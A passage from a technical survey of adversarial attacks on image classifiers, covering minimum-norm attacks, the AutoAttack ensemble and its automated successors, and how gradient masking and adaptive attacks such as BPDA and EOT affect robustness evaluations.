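For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a score of 1, this gives the exact answer at once, 1/5 in ℓ2 and 1/7 in ℓ∞. DDN would need more than 30 iterations to shrink its radius that far. After the first misclassification, FMN multiplies ε by 1 − γ after each success and by 1 + γ after each failure. After a success, it also caps ε at the smallest successful norm so far. The factor γ starts at 0.05 or 0.3 and falls almost to zero, which damps the oscillation in the table. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings automatically, describes a version that starts with no limit on ε so that the attack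 can explore freely in its first steps.

FMN also projects the perturbation into the ball instead of always rescaling it to the full radius. For example, if the ℓ∞ perturbation is (0.04, 0.01) and the new radius is 0.03, rescaling gives (0.03, 0.0075), while FMN clips only the first value and gives (0.03, 0.01). Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling stops an attack from exploring nearby directions, especially in norms that favour changes to few pixels.

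APGD-min, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026, keeps APGD's gradient steps but gives each image its own radius, starting from the same kind of estimate as FMN and adjusting it in the same way. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, so if the radius shrinks by 5%, the step does too. At checkpoints, the attack halves the step and returns to the adversarial example with the smallest perturbation found so far, whereas ordinary APGD returns to the point with the highest loss. One run therefore replaces the series of runs needed to search over budgets.

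### Is C&W the strongest ℓ2 attack?

C&W long had a reputation as the most effective white-box ℓ2 attack in the literature. Rony and colleagues described it that way in 2018, then compared it with DDN on ordinarily trained networks, using 1,000 images from each data set. The table gives the average ℓ2 norm of the successful perturbations.

| Data set | C&W, original settings | Gradients per image for C&W | DDN, 100 iterations | DDN, 1,000 iterations |
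|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 54,007 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 21,309 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

C&W found smaller perturbations than DDN only on MNIST, where they were 2% smaller than those from the longer DDN run. On ImageNet, C&W took more than 35 hours. DDN found smaller perturbations in under 10 minutes with 100 iterations, but failed on 0.4% of the images. The comparison slightly favours C&W because DDN had to round its images to 256 levels.

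More computation barely improves C&W's success rate. Zhang and colleagues ran it on MNIST with 3, 5 and 10 steps of binary search. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.41, it succeeded on 62.7%, 63.1% and 63.2% of digits, compared with 66.3% for MarginAttack. In a separate timing test with 200 iterations per run, C&W with ten search steps took 16.0 seconds per batch, while MarginAttack took 3.0 seconds.

Differences between attacks can be larger on robust models. Pintor and colleagues gave each attack about 1,000 queries per run and kept the best of several settings for every image. On the MNIST challenge network, the median perturbation was 4.22 for C&W, 1.71 for DDN and 1.23 for FMN. Judged by C&W alone, the network would seem more than three times as robust as it does under FMN. The cause may be the network's thresholding filters, which make many gradients zero. On the CIFAR-10 challenge network, the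 medians were much closer, at 0.67, 0.64 and 0.61. When each attack used a single setting for all images, C&W's median rose to 0.86, while DDN's and FMN's rose only to 0.66 and 0.67.

Cinà and colleagues limited every attack to 2,000 queries per image, and on each of five CIFAR-10 models at least one other ℓ2 attack came closer than C&W to the smallest known perturbations. The limit left C&W a small fraction of its original computation, so this comparison tests efficiency. But Rony and colleagues had earlier allowed C&W the full amount, and another attack still outperformed it on two of three data sets.

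C&W is therefore no longer the strongest ℓ2 attack in general, and it is one of the slowest, but it can still strengthen a group of attacks. On Rony and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, at a budget of 1.5, C&W reduced accuracy to 42.1% and DDN reduced it to 45.2%, while C&W, DDN and DeepFool together reduced it to 40.8%. Scionis and colleagues nevertheless omitted C&W from their 2026 pool of attacks.

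### Why the gains are larger in ℓ2

Minimum-norm attacks can compete in ℓ∞, but they offer less of an advantage there than in ℓ2. MarginAttack reduced the accuracy of the MNIST challenge network to 88.84%, close to the 88.79% of the best entry at the time. In Cinà and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, APGD with a search over budgets beat every attack designed for the minimum-norm problem in ℓ∞ but only tied with DDN in ℓ2.

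Part of the reason is that the two norms behave differently. The ℓ2 norm responds smoothly to every pixel value, so an attack can reduce it by gradient descent or rescale a perturbation without altering its direction. Shrinking the largest entry of a perturbation doesn't reduce its ℓ∞ norm if another entry is just as large, and good ℓ∞ attacks typically push thousands of values to the limit together. Fixing the limit and stepping along the sign of the gradient therefore works well for ℓ∞.

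Scionis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that ℓ∞ attacks have little room left to improve because researchers have concentrated on them for so long. They combined several minimum-norm attacks, with up to 12,000 queries per image, and compared the combination with AutoAttack at the usual budgets. Robust accuracy was equal to or lower than under AutoAttack on 29 of 30 models in ℓ2, but on only 13 in ℓ∞.

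But the ℓ2 advantage depends heavily on how the models were trained. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the minimum-norm attacks and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.1 percentage points. On the ten ImageNet models, all trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the minimum-norm attacks lowered ℓ2 robust accuracy by 0.4 to 4.8 points more than AutoAttack did. At the standard ℓ2 budget, they therefore mainly correct the scores of models that were not trained for ℓ2 robustness.

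## AutoAttack: a fixed ensemble in place of a tuned attack

By 2020 researchers had many strong attacks, but those who proposed a defence usually tested it themselves. They chose the attack, its loss, its step size and the number of restarts, and a poor choice made the defence look stronger. Croce and Hein noted that later attacks had broken many promising defences, and that readers could hardly judge a new one without an independent test. Most papers relied on PGD or weaker versions of it. Some researchers tried to follow the testing guidelines of Carlini and colleagues and still overstated their model's robustness.

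Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a reliable test that needed no retuning for each defence. They proposed AutoAttack, a group of four attacks that run with the same settings on every model.

### Four attacks with fixed settings

| Attack | What it searches for | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | any error within the budget | 1 | 100 iterations |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | an error towards one chosen class | 9 | 100 iterations |
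| Targeted FAB | the smallest change that reaches one chosen class | 9 | 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | any error within the budget, without gradients | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits. Targeted FAB uses only the boundary between the true class and the target, so the computation it needs does not grow with the number of classes. AutoAttack counts the attack as successful if the change it finds is no larger than ε.

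Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses only the model's score for each class, so AutoAttack is not a purely white-box test. AutoAttack's results are still valid upper bounds on robust accuracy under the white-box threat model, because an attacker who can read the parameters can also run any black-box attack.

Melamed and colleagues counted 9,727 passes per image for AutoAttack, more than half of which are Square Attack's 5,000 queries. The total number of passes depends on the model, since an image that one attack has broken needs no further attacks. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) counted about 64 million passes on the CIFAR-10 test set for a model with 65.88% robust accuracy, and about 5 million for a model with 1.35%.

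### How Square Attack searches

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built their method on random search. Under an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour channel up or down by the full ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose up or down at random, and set the change to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
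3. Run the new image through the model. Keep the square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with new squares, making them smaller on a fixed schedule, until the model errs or the queries run out.

Except where pixel values are clipped to the valid range, every image Square Attack tries is at a corner of the ℓ∞ cube, where successful perturbations usually lie. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the image, with a side of 29 pixels on CIFAR-10. The area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries, so the side shrinks to 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 and 4 pixels. Shrinking the squares plays the same role as shrinking the steps in APGD.

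Squares suit the way most image classifiers work. The first layer slides a small window, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and computes its output from the values inside. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete 3 by 3 windows. A 3 by 12 strip has the same number of pixels but contains only 10, and 36 scattered pixels may contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the most windows. On a normally trained ImageNet network, their attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with scattered pixels.

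An ℓ2 limit applies to the length of the whole change to the image, so the attack has to reduce the change in one region to increase it in another. It picks two square windows, removes the change in one and enlarges the change in the other. If the windows don't overlap and hold changes of length 0.3 and 0.4, removing the second lets the first grow to √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 while the total length stays the same.

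Square Attack can beat white-box attacks on some models. On an MNIST network trained with TRADES, it reduced accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best earlier white-box attack. That took up to 50 restarts of 20,000 queries, far more than AutoAttack uses. Even with 5,000 queries, it matched or beat each of AutoAttack's other three attacks on all nine MNIST models in Croce and Hein's study. It was much weaker on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, where it typically left accuracy 6 to 10 points higher than targeted APGD did.

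### Why a union beats its members

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, one attack breaks images 1 to 5 and another breaks images 3 to 7. Robust accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 30% under the two combined, because together they break images 1 to 7. If both attacks had broken images 1 to 5, the combined figure would have stayed at 50%, so combining attacks helps only when they succeed on different images.

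Croce and Hein found such gains on a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang. Accuracy was 29.73% under targeted APGD and 29.10% under targeted FAB, the best single attack. The four attacks together lowered it to 26.93%, breaking 217 more of the 10,000 test images than targeted FAB alone. On a network by Carmon and colleagues, which was also trained on additional images, the four attacks together broke only one more image than targeted APGD alone.

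For models like the second, the other attacks are mainly a safeguard. At worst, APGD with cross-entropy fell 89 points short of the best single attack on the same model, Square Attack fell 70 short and targeted FAB 59. Targeted APGD was always within 12 points of the best.

### The 2020 study

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, 43 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. Most came from recent papers at leading conferences. Croce and Hein used the original models where they could get them and otherwise retrained them with the published code. They tested models with a random component separately.

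For 48 of the 49 models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported. The median reduction across all 49 was 3.9 percentage points, but the reduction was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. The table gives some examples.

| Network | Data set and norm | Published | AutoAttack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al. | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 62.5% | 59.53% | −2.97 |
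| Qin et al. | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.81% | 52.84% | +0.03 |
| Mądry et al. | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
| Wang and Zhang | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 66.9% | 26.93% | −39.97 |
| Taghanaki et al. | MNIST, ℓ∞ | 64.25% | 0.00% | −64.25 |
| Engstrom et al. | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 70.11% | 69.24% | −0.87 |
| Engstrom et al. | ImageNet, ℓ2 | 35.09% | 28.3% | −6.79 |

AutoAttack changed the ranking of defences. Wang and Zhang's network had the second-highest published robust accuracy among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, but came 22nd under AutoAttack. Seven of the 25 had higher published robust accuracy than the network trained by Mądry's method, but scored lower than it under AutoAttack. The best models all used some form of adversarial training.

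Some of the original papers tested only a subset of the images, so differences of about a percentage point may partly reflect which images they used, but sampling cannot explain the large differences. Much of the improvement came from targeted APGD, which alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 45 of the 49 models. Targeted FAB did so for 39, APGD with cross-entropy for 21 and Square Attack for 17.

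The one exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, whose published figure was lower than AutoAttack's by three images in 10,000. They had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 gradient evaluations per image. AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries without gradients. Authors could therefore test their own defence properly with a hand-tuned attack, but this took much more computation.

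### Smaller corrections in ℓ2

AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of the five CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2 robustness by 0.09 to 3.92 points, and by less than 1.2 points for four of them. The corrections were small partly because all five models used adversarial training or a closely related method, and none collapsed under a better attack, as Wang and Zhang's defence did. Defences that collapsed in this way had the largest ℓ∞ corrections.

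A fairer comparison uses papers that supplied models for both norms. The table shows how many points AutoAttack took off each published figure.

| Networks | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ding et al., CIFAR-10 | 5.74 | 0.09 |
| Engstrom et al., CIFAR-10 | 4.04 | 0.87 |
| Rice et al., CIFAR-10 | 4.58 | 3.92 |
| Engstrom et al., ImageNet | 5.78 | 6.79 |

The ℓ2 correction is much smaller for the first two pairs, slightly smaller for the third and larger for the fourth. Step size and loss make little difference on these ℓ2 models, so careless PGD settings would have overstated robust accuracy by less than in ℓ∞. But an attack can also be weak because it runs for too few iterations or tries too few target classes. On the ImageNet ℓ2 model, even untargeted APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 31.5%, below the published 35.09%, which suggests that the original attack was weak. The ImageNet results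 are less precise because they use only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points.

In ℓ2, targeted APGD alone gave the same robust accuracy on all six models as the four attacks together. AutoAttack was in effect a single attack on these models, so agreement among its parts is weak evidence about whether a different kind of ℓ2 search might find more errors.

### A minimal test that became a verdict

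Croce and Hein argued that AutoAttack should be the minimal test for any new defence, because it performed well on all the models they tried with fairly little computation and no tuning. They did not present it as the ultimate attack. On this view, a poor result is enough to reject a defence's claim of robustness, but a good result only makes further testing worthwhile.

Many later papers use AutoAttack as the final measurement. The RobustBench leaderboard adopted it as its standard test in 2020, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) calls a top rank on RobustBench compelling evidence that a method works. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) presents AutoAttack as a reliable estimate of worst-case robustness.

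The 2020 study compared AutoAttack with earlier evaluations but could not measure how many adversarial examples both had missed. A fixed test also lets designers adjust a defence, knowingly or not, until it resists those four attacks in particular. Croce and colleagues anticipated this and invited outside researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks to RobustBench. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes an automated search for attacks suited to each defence. On ten models, the search found 3% to 50% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack.

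Some researchers run a shorter version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as too weak to matter for its models and uses fewer steps to save computation. Its figures are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench as a result, so the two aren't directly comparable. Comparisons within the paper are fair because it uses the same shortened test for every model.

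By contrast, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack is too strong, making changes at 8/255 in ℓ∞ that simple detection algorithms spot so easily that they would almost never succeed in practice. This is a reasonable objection for deployed systems, which may check their inputs. It does not make the measured robust accuracy wrong, because the threat model contains no detector and AutoAttack does not try to evade one. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for changes that fool both it and the classifier.

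### Composite Adversarial Attacks

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's members by hand, and later researchers automated the choice. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (CAA), Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) also changed how the attacks combine, running them in series so that each starts from the image the previous one produced. An early attack can bring the image close to the decision boundary, and a later one can push it across. Between attacks, CAA clips or rescales the total change to keep it within the budget.

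A genetic algorithm searches for the best sequence of attacks. It recombines and randomly alters a population of candidate sequences, favouring those that leave low accuracy after few gradient evaluations. For ℓ∞, each position in a sequence can hold one of six attacks or no attack, with eight possible budgets and eight possible lengths. That gives (7 × 8 × 8)³, or about 90 million, sequences of three. The resulting sequence was two rounds of MultiTargeted followed by an attack with the margin loss.

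Chaining attacks seems to help. Mao and colleagues also searched for an ordinary union of attacks that used the same number of gradient evaluations per image (800). On seven CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was 0.20 to 0.86 points lower under the chain than under the union.

The sequence found on one model also worked on others. It lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.68 points more than AutoAttack did on the seven models. On two CIFAR-10 models in ℓ2, the gains over AutoAttack were 0.04 and 0.11 points. They were larger on ImageNet, at 1.73 and 2.13 points in ℓ∞ and 0.16 and 1.12 in ℓ2, but those tests used 1,000 images and two models per norm. Liu, Cheng and colleagues later beat AutoAttack by at most 0.14 points on three other robust ImageNet models in ℓ∞, so a gain of two points may not be typical.

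### AutoAE

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduced AutoAE, which builds a union of attacks greedily. It starts with no attacks and, at each stage, adds the attack and step count that break the most new images per step. It stops when no attack in the pool breaks a new image or when the total would exceed 1,000 steps.

In the ten-image example, suppose the attack that breaks images 1 to 5 takes 100 steps and the attack that breaks images 3 to 7 takes 50. A third attack takes 25 steps and breaks only image 8. AutoAE first picks the 50-step attack, which breaks 0.1 images per step. The 100-step attack would then add only images 1 and 2, or 0.02 images per step, while the third attack would add 0.04. AutoAE therefore picks the third attack next, although it is the weakest of the three on its own.

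Adding an attack to an ensemble never breaks more new images than adding it to a smaller ensemble contained in the first. Liu, Peng and Tang used this property of diminishing returns to prove that AutoAE achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same total number of steps. The guarantee is loose, since if the best ensemble would break half the images, AutoAE is guaranteed to break only about 32%. It also covers only the model and images used to build the ensemble.

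The practical evidence for AutoAE is stronger. It built one ensemble for each norm, using two CIFAR-10 models that ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. Without further changes, the ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack and CAA on 44 of 45 leading RobustBench models, and on 29 they gave the lowest robust accuracy then known. The improvements were tiny. On the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞, AutoAE lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.09 points more than AutoAttack did. Scionis and colleagues point out that the method allocates its steps for a single perturbation budget, so it does not extend to a whole robustness curve.

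### Adaptive Auto Attack

Adaptive Auto Attack (A3), by Liu, Cheng and colleagues, is one gradient attack with many restarts. It saves computation in two ways.

The first is a better choice of starting points. Liu, Cheng and colleagues found that, in output-diversified initialisation, the random class weights that led to successful attacks followed a pattern that differed between models. On most models they tended to be negative for the true class and positive for the class that the model ended up predicting. A3 therefore uses random weights in its first restart, records which ones worked and draws later weights to match their signs. When the researchers reversed the signs as a check, accuracy on the adversarial interpolation defence was 55.47%, compared with 42.52% for random weights and 40.01% for the learned signs.

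A3 also saves computation by dropping difficult images. Before each restart, it ranks the remaining images by their loss, drops those that seem furthest from being misclassified, and counts them as robust. The share it drops rises from zero to 97%, and the images that remain get longer runs.

A3 reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on each of 35 CIFAR-10 and 12 CIFAR-100 models, by an average of 0.1 points. Most of the differences on CIFAR-10 were between 0.04 and 0.16 points, and the largest was 0.46. On eight ℓ2 models, the differences ranged from zero to 0.08 points. A3 needed on average about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes and a fifth of its backward passes. Part of the saving in forward passes comes from having no equivalent of Square Attack's 5,000 queries.

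Three CIFAR-10 networks appear in both the CAA and A3 studies. The table gives their ℓ∞ robust accuracy, with one column for the CAA sequence found on another model and another for a new sequence found for each network.

| Network | AutoAttack | CAA, reused | CAA, new search | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al. | 59.53% | 59.45% | 59.38% | 59.42% |
| Hendrycks et al. | 54.92% | 54.82% | 54.69% | 54.76% |
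| Ding et al. | 41.44% | 40.87% | 40.69% | 41.27% |

The new search gave the lowest figure each time, but it brings back the per-model tuning that AutoAttack was meant to remove. An algorithm now does that tuning instead of the defence's developers. Mao and colleagues report that one search takes about three days of GPU time. A3 uses the same settings for every model and came within 0.07 points of the search on the first two networks.

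## Gradient masking and attacks adapted to one defence

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients. A model can therefore score well because its gradients are useless to these attacks, even if small changes to nearly every image would make the model misclassify it.

Suppose a designer rounds every logit of an undefended network to the nearest thousandth. Almost every image keeps its label, and the smallest change that causes an error stays practically the same. But a tiny change to a pixel no longer alters the rounded logits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. Robust accuracy under PGD jumps from near zero to the network's ordinary accuracy, although true robust accuracy is still near zero. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues give an example of this kind in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and point out that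 an attacker can still estimate the gradient by making larger changes to the pixels and comparing the outputs.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients vanish or are misleading, so gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist. In a truly robust model, the gradients remain useful, but for most images the decision boundary lies beyond the perturbation budget. A weak attack gives the same high robust accuracy in both cases. In one CIFAR-10 network, for example, the logits were so large that rounding error made the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

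### Three forms of masking and their remedies

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three ways a defence's design can deprive attackers of useful gradients, and describes how an attack can overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect gradients caused by numerical errors or by operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. One defence, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 changes no bit, so the gradient is zero. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real defence on the forward pass, but replace the operation that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the operation changes the image only slightly,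 the approximation can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. For example, if a defence rounds a pixel value of 0.47 to 0.5, and the margin falls at a rate of 3 at 0.5, the attacker uses that rate at 0.47 as well. The gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on the forward pass too made the attack much weaker against some defences and useless against others.

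Gradients become random when the defence randomly alters the image or the network each time it runs. Attackers counter this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. Suppose the loss rises at an average rate of 1 as a pixel value increases, but each draw gives a rate of 4 or −2 with equal probability. A single draw has the wrong sign half the time. The average of 10 draws has the wrong sign about 17% of the time, and the average of 100 less than 0.1% of the time. Each attack step requires one gradient computation per draw.

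Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a long loop before classifying it. The gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.8 multiply to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.25 to about 5 × 10⁹. The attacker can avoid this by reparameterisation, which means writing the image as x = h(z) and searching over z. The function h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, so the attacker can omit the loop from the gradient.

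Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on broken gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The table lists the defences for which a clear earlier figure is available.

| Defence | What interferes with the gradient | Earlier accuracy | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
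| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | conversion to bits | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | conversion to bits | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, ImageNet | image repair, partly random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | a long clean-up by a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the resizing defence had considered an attack over many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. EOT carries out this kind of attack. The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces a digit with the closest one that a generative model can produce. In theory, reparameterisation defeats it entirely, but the defence's search for the closest digit is imperfect and disturbs the attacker's images, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and succeeded on 45% of digits.

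The two defences without broken gradients both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not lower their claimed accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept only 30%, so the encoding made adversarial training worse. Its training used a weak attack, and the network learned to resist only that attack.

### Warning signs

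Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- a single gradient step succeeds more often than many steps;
- a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one;
- an attack with an unlimited budget leaves accuracy above zero;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each of these signs shows that the gradient attack is missing adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding showed one of them before anyone broke the defence. Its reported accuracy was 80% under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% under a black-box attack that used adversarial images made for a different network.

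Two networks in Croce and Hein's study of AutoAttack show how such signs look in practice.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang et al. | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao et al. | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On Pang and colleagues' network, APGD with cross-entropy did far worse than the black-box Square Attack. Targeted APGD, which uses a different loss, succeeded on every image. The gradients of the logits were therefore usable, and APGD with cross-entropy did poorly only because of how that loss combines them.

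Changing the loss did not make the gradient attacks effective against Xiao and colleagues' network. FAB did not break any images, and Square Attack's random search was the strongest of the four attacks. The network uses a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, making the logits jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by jumps, even though the largest perturbation plotted was 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient describes only the current flat stretch. FAB probably failed because it relies on a linear approximation that extends to the decision boundary.

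Randomness can exaggerate robustness in the same way. Croce and Hein tested three energy-based models, JEM-0, JEM-1 and JEM-10, which learn how typical an image is as well as how to classify it. The published robust accuracies at 8/255 were 19.8%, 41.8% and 47.6%, so the random component, which has little influence on JEM-0, seemed to add up to 28 points. AutoAttack reduced these to 6.36%, 8.15% and 9.92%, a difference of less than 4 points. Croce and Hein achieved this without needing EOT, by attacking JEM-0 as if it had no random component and reusing the same images on the other two models.

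A model can mask its gradients without showing the warning signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs do not cover every case. Comparing white-box with black-box attacks is especially doubtful for random models. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that black-box attacks can also be weak against randomised ensembles. Both kinds of attack may then fail, and the comparison shows nothing unusual.

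### Automated checks

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such signs into measurements that a program can make while an attack runs.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or its calculation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the loss changes by at least 10% on average within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
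| Silent success | the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later, harmless image | return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last 10 steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | the image fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself | include every part of the defence |
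| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails with no limit on the change | another loss |

The third indicator detects a simple programming error, in which an attack returns the last image of a run even if an earlier one fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

They tested the indicators on seven defences that earlier work had shown to be weak, using 100 images for each. The table shows five of these defences. The last column gives the accuracy after applying the remedies that the indicators pointed to.

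| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

APGD did about as well as the repaired attack on three of the five, but the loss it needed varied among them. On the other two, it left far too many images unbroken with either loss. The main difficulty with JPEG compression was that APGD could not differentiate through it, so Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on the network without the compression and tested the resulting images on the full defence. The repaired attack used BPDA to include the compression.

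The first four remedies are fairly mechanical, but the last two require someone to understand the defence and design a new loss or stand-in. The indicators can also flag evaluations that have little wrong with them. Six published robust models triggered the sixth indicator, and Pintor and colleagues called the models' evaluations unreliable. One was Carmon and colleagues' network, which triggered it on three or four of ten images. Yet the attack that Mao and colleagues' search found for that network lowered its accuracy by only 0.15 points more than AutoAttack did. Evidently, gradient attacks can get stuck far from an image and still work well within the usual perturbation limit.

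AutoAttack has a simpler set of checks, which date from September 2021 according to Ecosyste.ms's copy of its documentation. According to Pintor and colleagues, AutoAttack prints a warning about problems such as random outputs or zero gradients, and RobustBench flags a result as potentially wrong if Square Attack leaves lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. Square Attack does leave lower accuracy on Xiao and colleagues' network. But a black-box search is harder than one with good gradients, so a model with masked gradients can pass this check because Square Attack runs out of queries.

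### Why no fixed attack is enough

A designer can adjust a defence until all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail, but this may not have removed any adversarial examples. Rounding the logits stops the three gradient attacks but not Square Attack, which keeps a new square if it lowers the margin. Adding random noise to the output hampers Square Attack too, because the margin may then fall by chance. A tester can average over many runs to reduce the noise, but the designer can then look for a change that makes averaging ineffective.

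Under this procedure the defender acts after the attacker, but the white-box threat model requires the attacker to act last. An adaptive attack restores that order because the tester designs it for one particular defence after that defence is complete.

In practice, the argument applies much more strongly to some defences than to others. Stronger attacks have typically lowered AutoAttack's figures for ordinary adversarially trained networks by only about 0.1 points. The large errors occur when a defence adds something unusual, such as randomness, a clean-up stage or a new way of combining outputs.

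By 2020 most researchers accepted the need for adaptive attacks, and nearly all new defence papers included one, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 using existing techniques. The researchers who proposed these defences had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence but had not adjusted it to their own.

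They designed their attack on k-winners-take-all around the flat stretches and jumps in the margin. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then estimated the average slope over a wider neighbourhood, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The 18.50% accuracy that AutoAttack measured for Xiao and colleagues' network may therefore be much too high, although the two tests used different networks.

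Another of the 13 defences, *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial images by adding noise to them and checking whether the logits shift unusually. Its claimed detection rate was 71.4%. It can detect images made by PGD, on which the model is abnormally confident, and images made by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which are so close to the decision boundary that noise often changes their label. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed each image until its logits matched those of a genuine image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. After they added EOT to the logit-matching loss, it caught none. EOT alone had not been enough, because averaging the gradient of an unsuitable loss still produces images that the detector catches.

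A third defence seemed strong by accident, because it applied an exponential and then a logarithm to the logits. These operations cancel out mathematically but make the computed gradients unstable. Attacks succeeded once the operations were removed.

### Purifying the image before classifying it

Many defences, including PixelDefend and ME-Net, try to remove the attacker's change before the classifier receives the image. Croce and Hein attacked ME-Net with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages 20 gradients at every step. Accuracy under attack fell from the published 52.8% to 26.3% for ME-Net with adversarial training, and from 40.8% to 18.2% for ME-Net without it.

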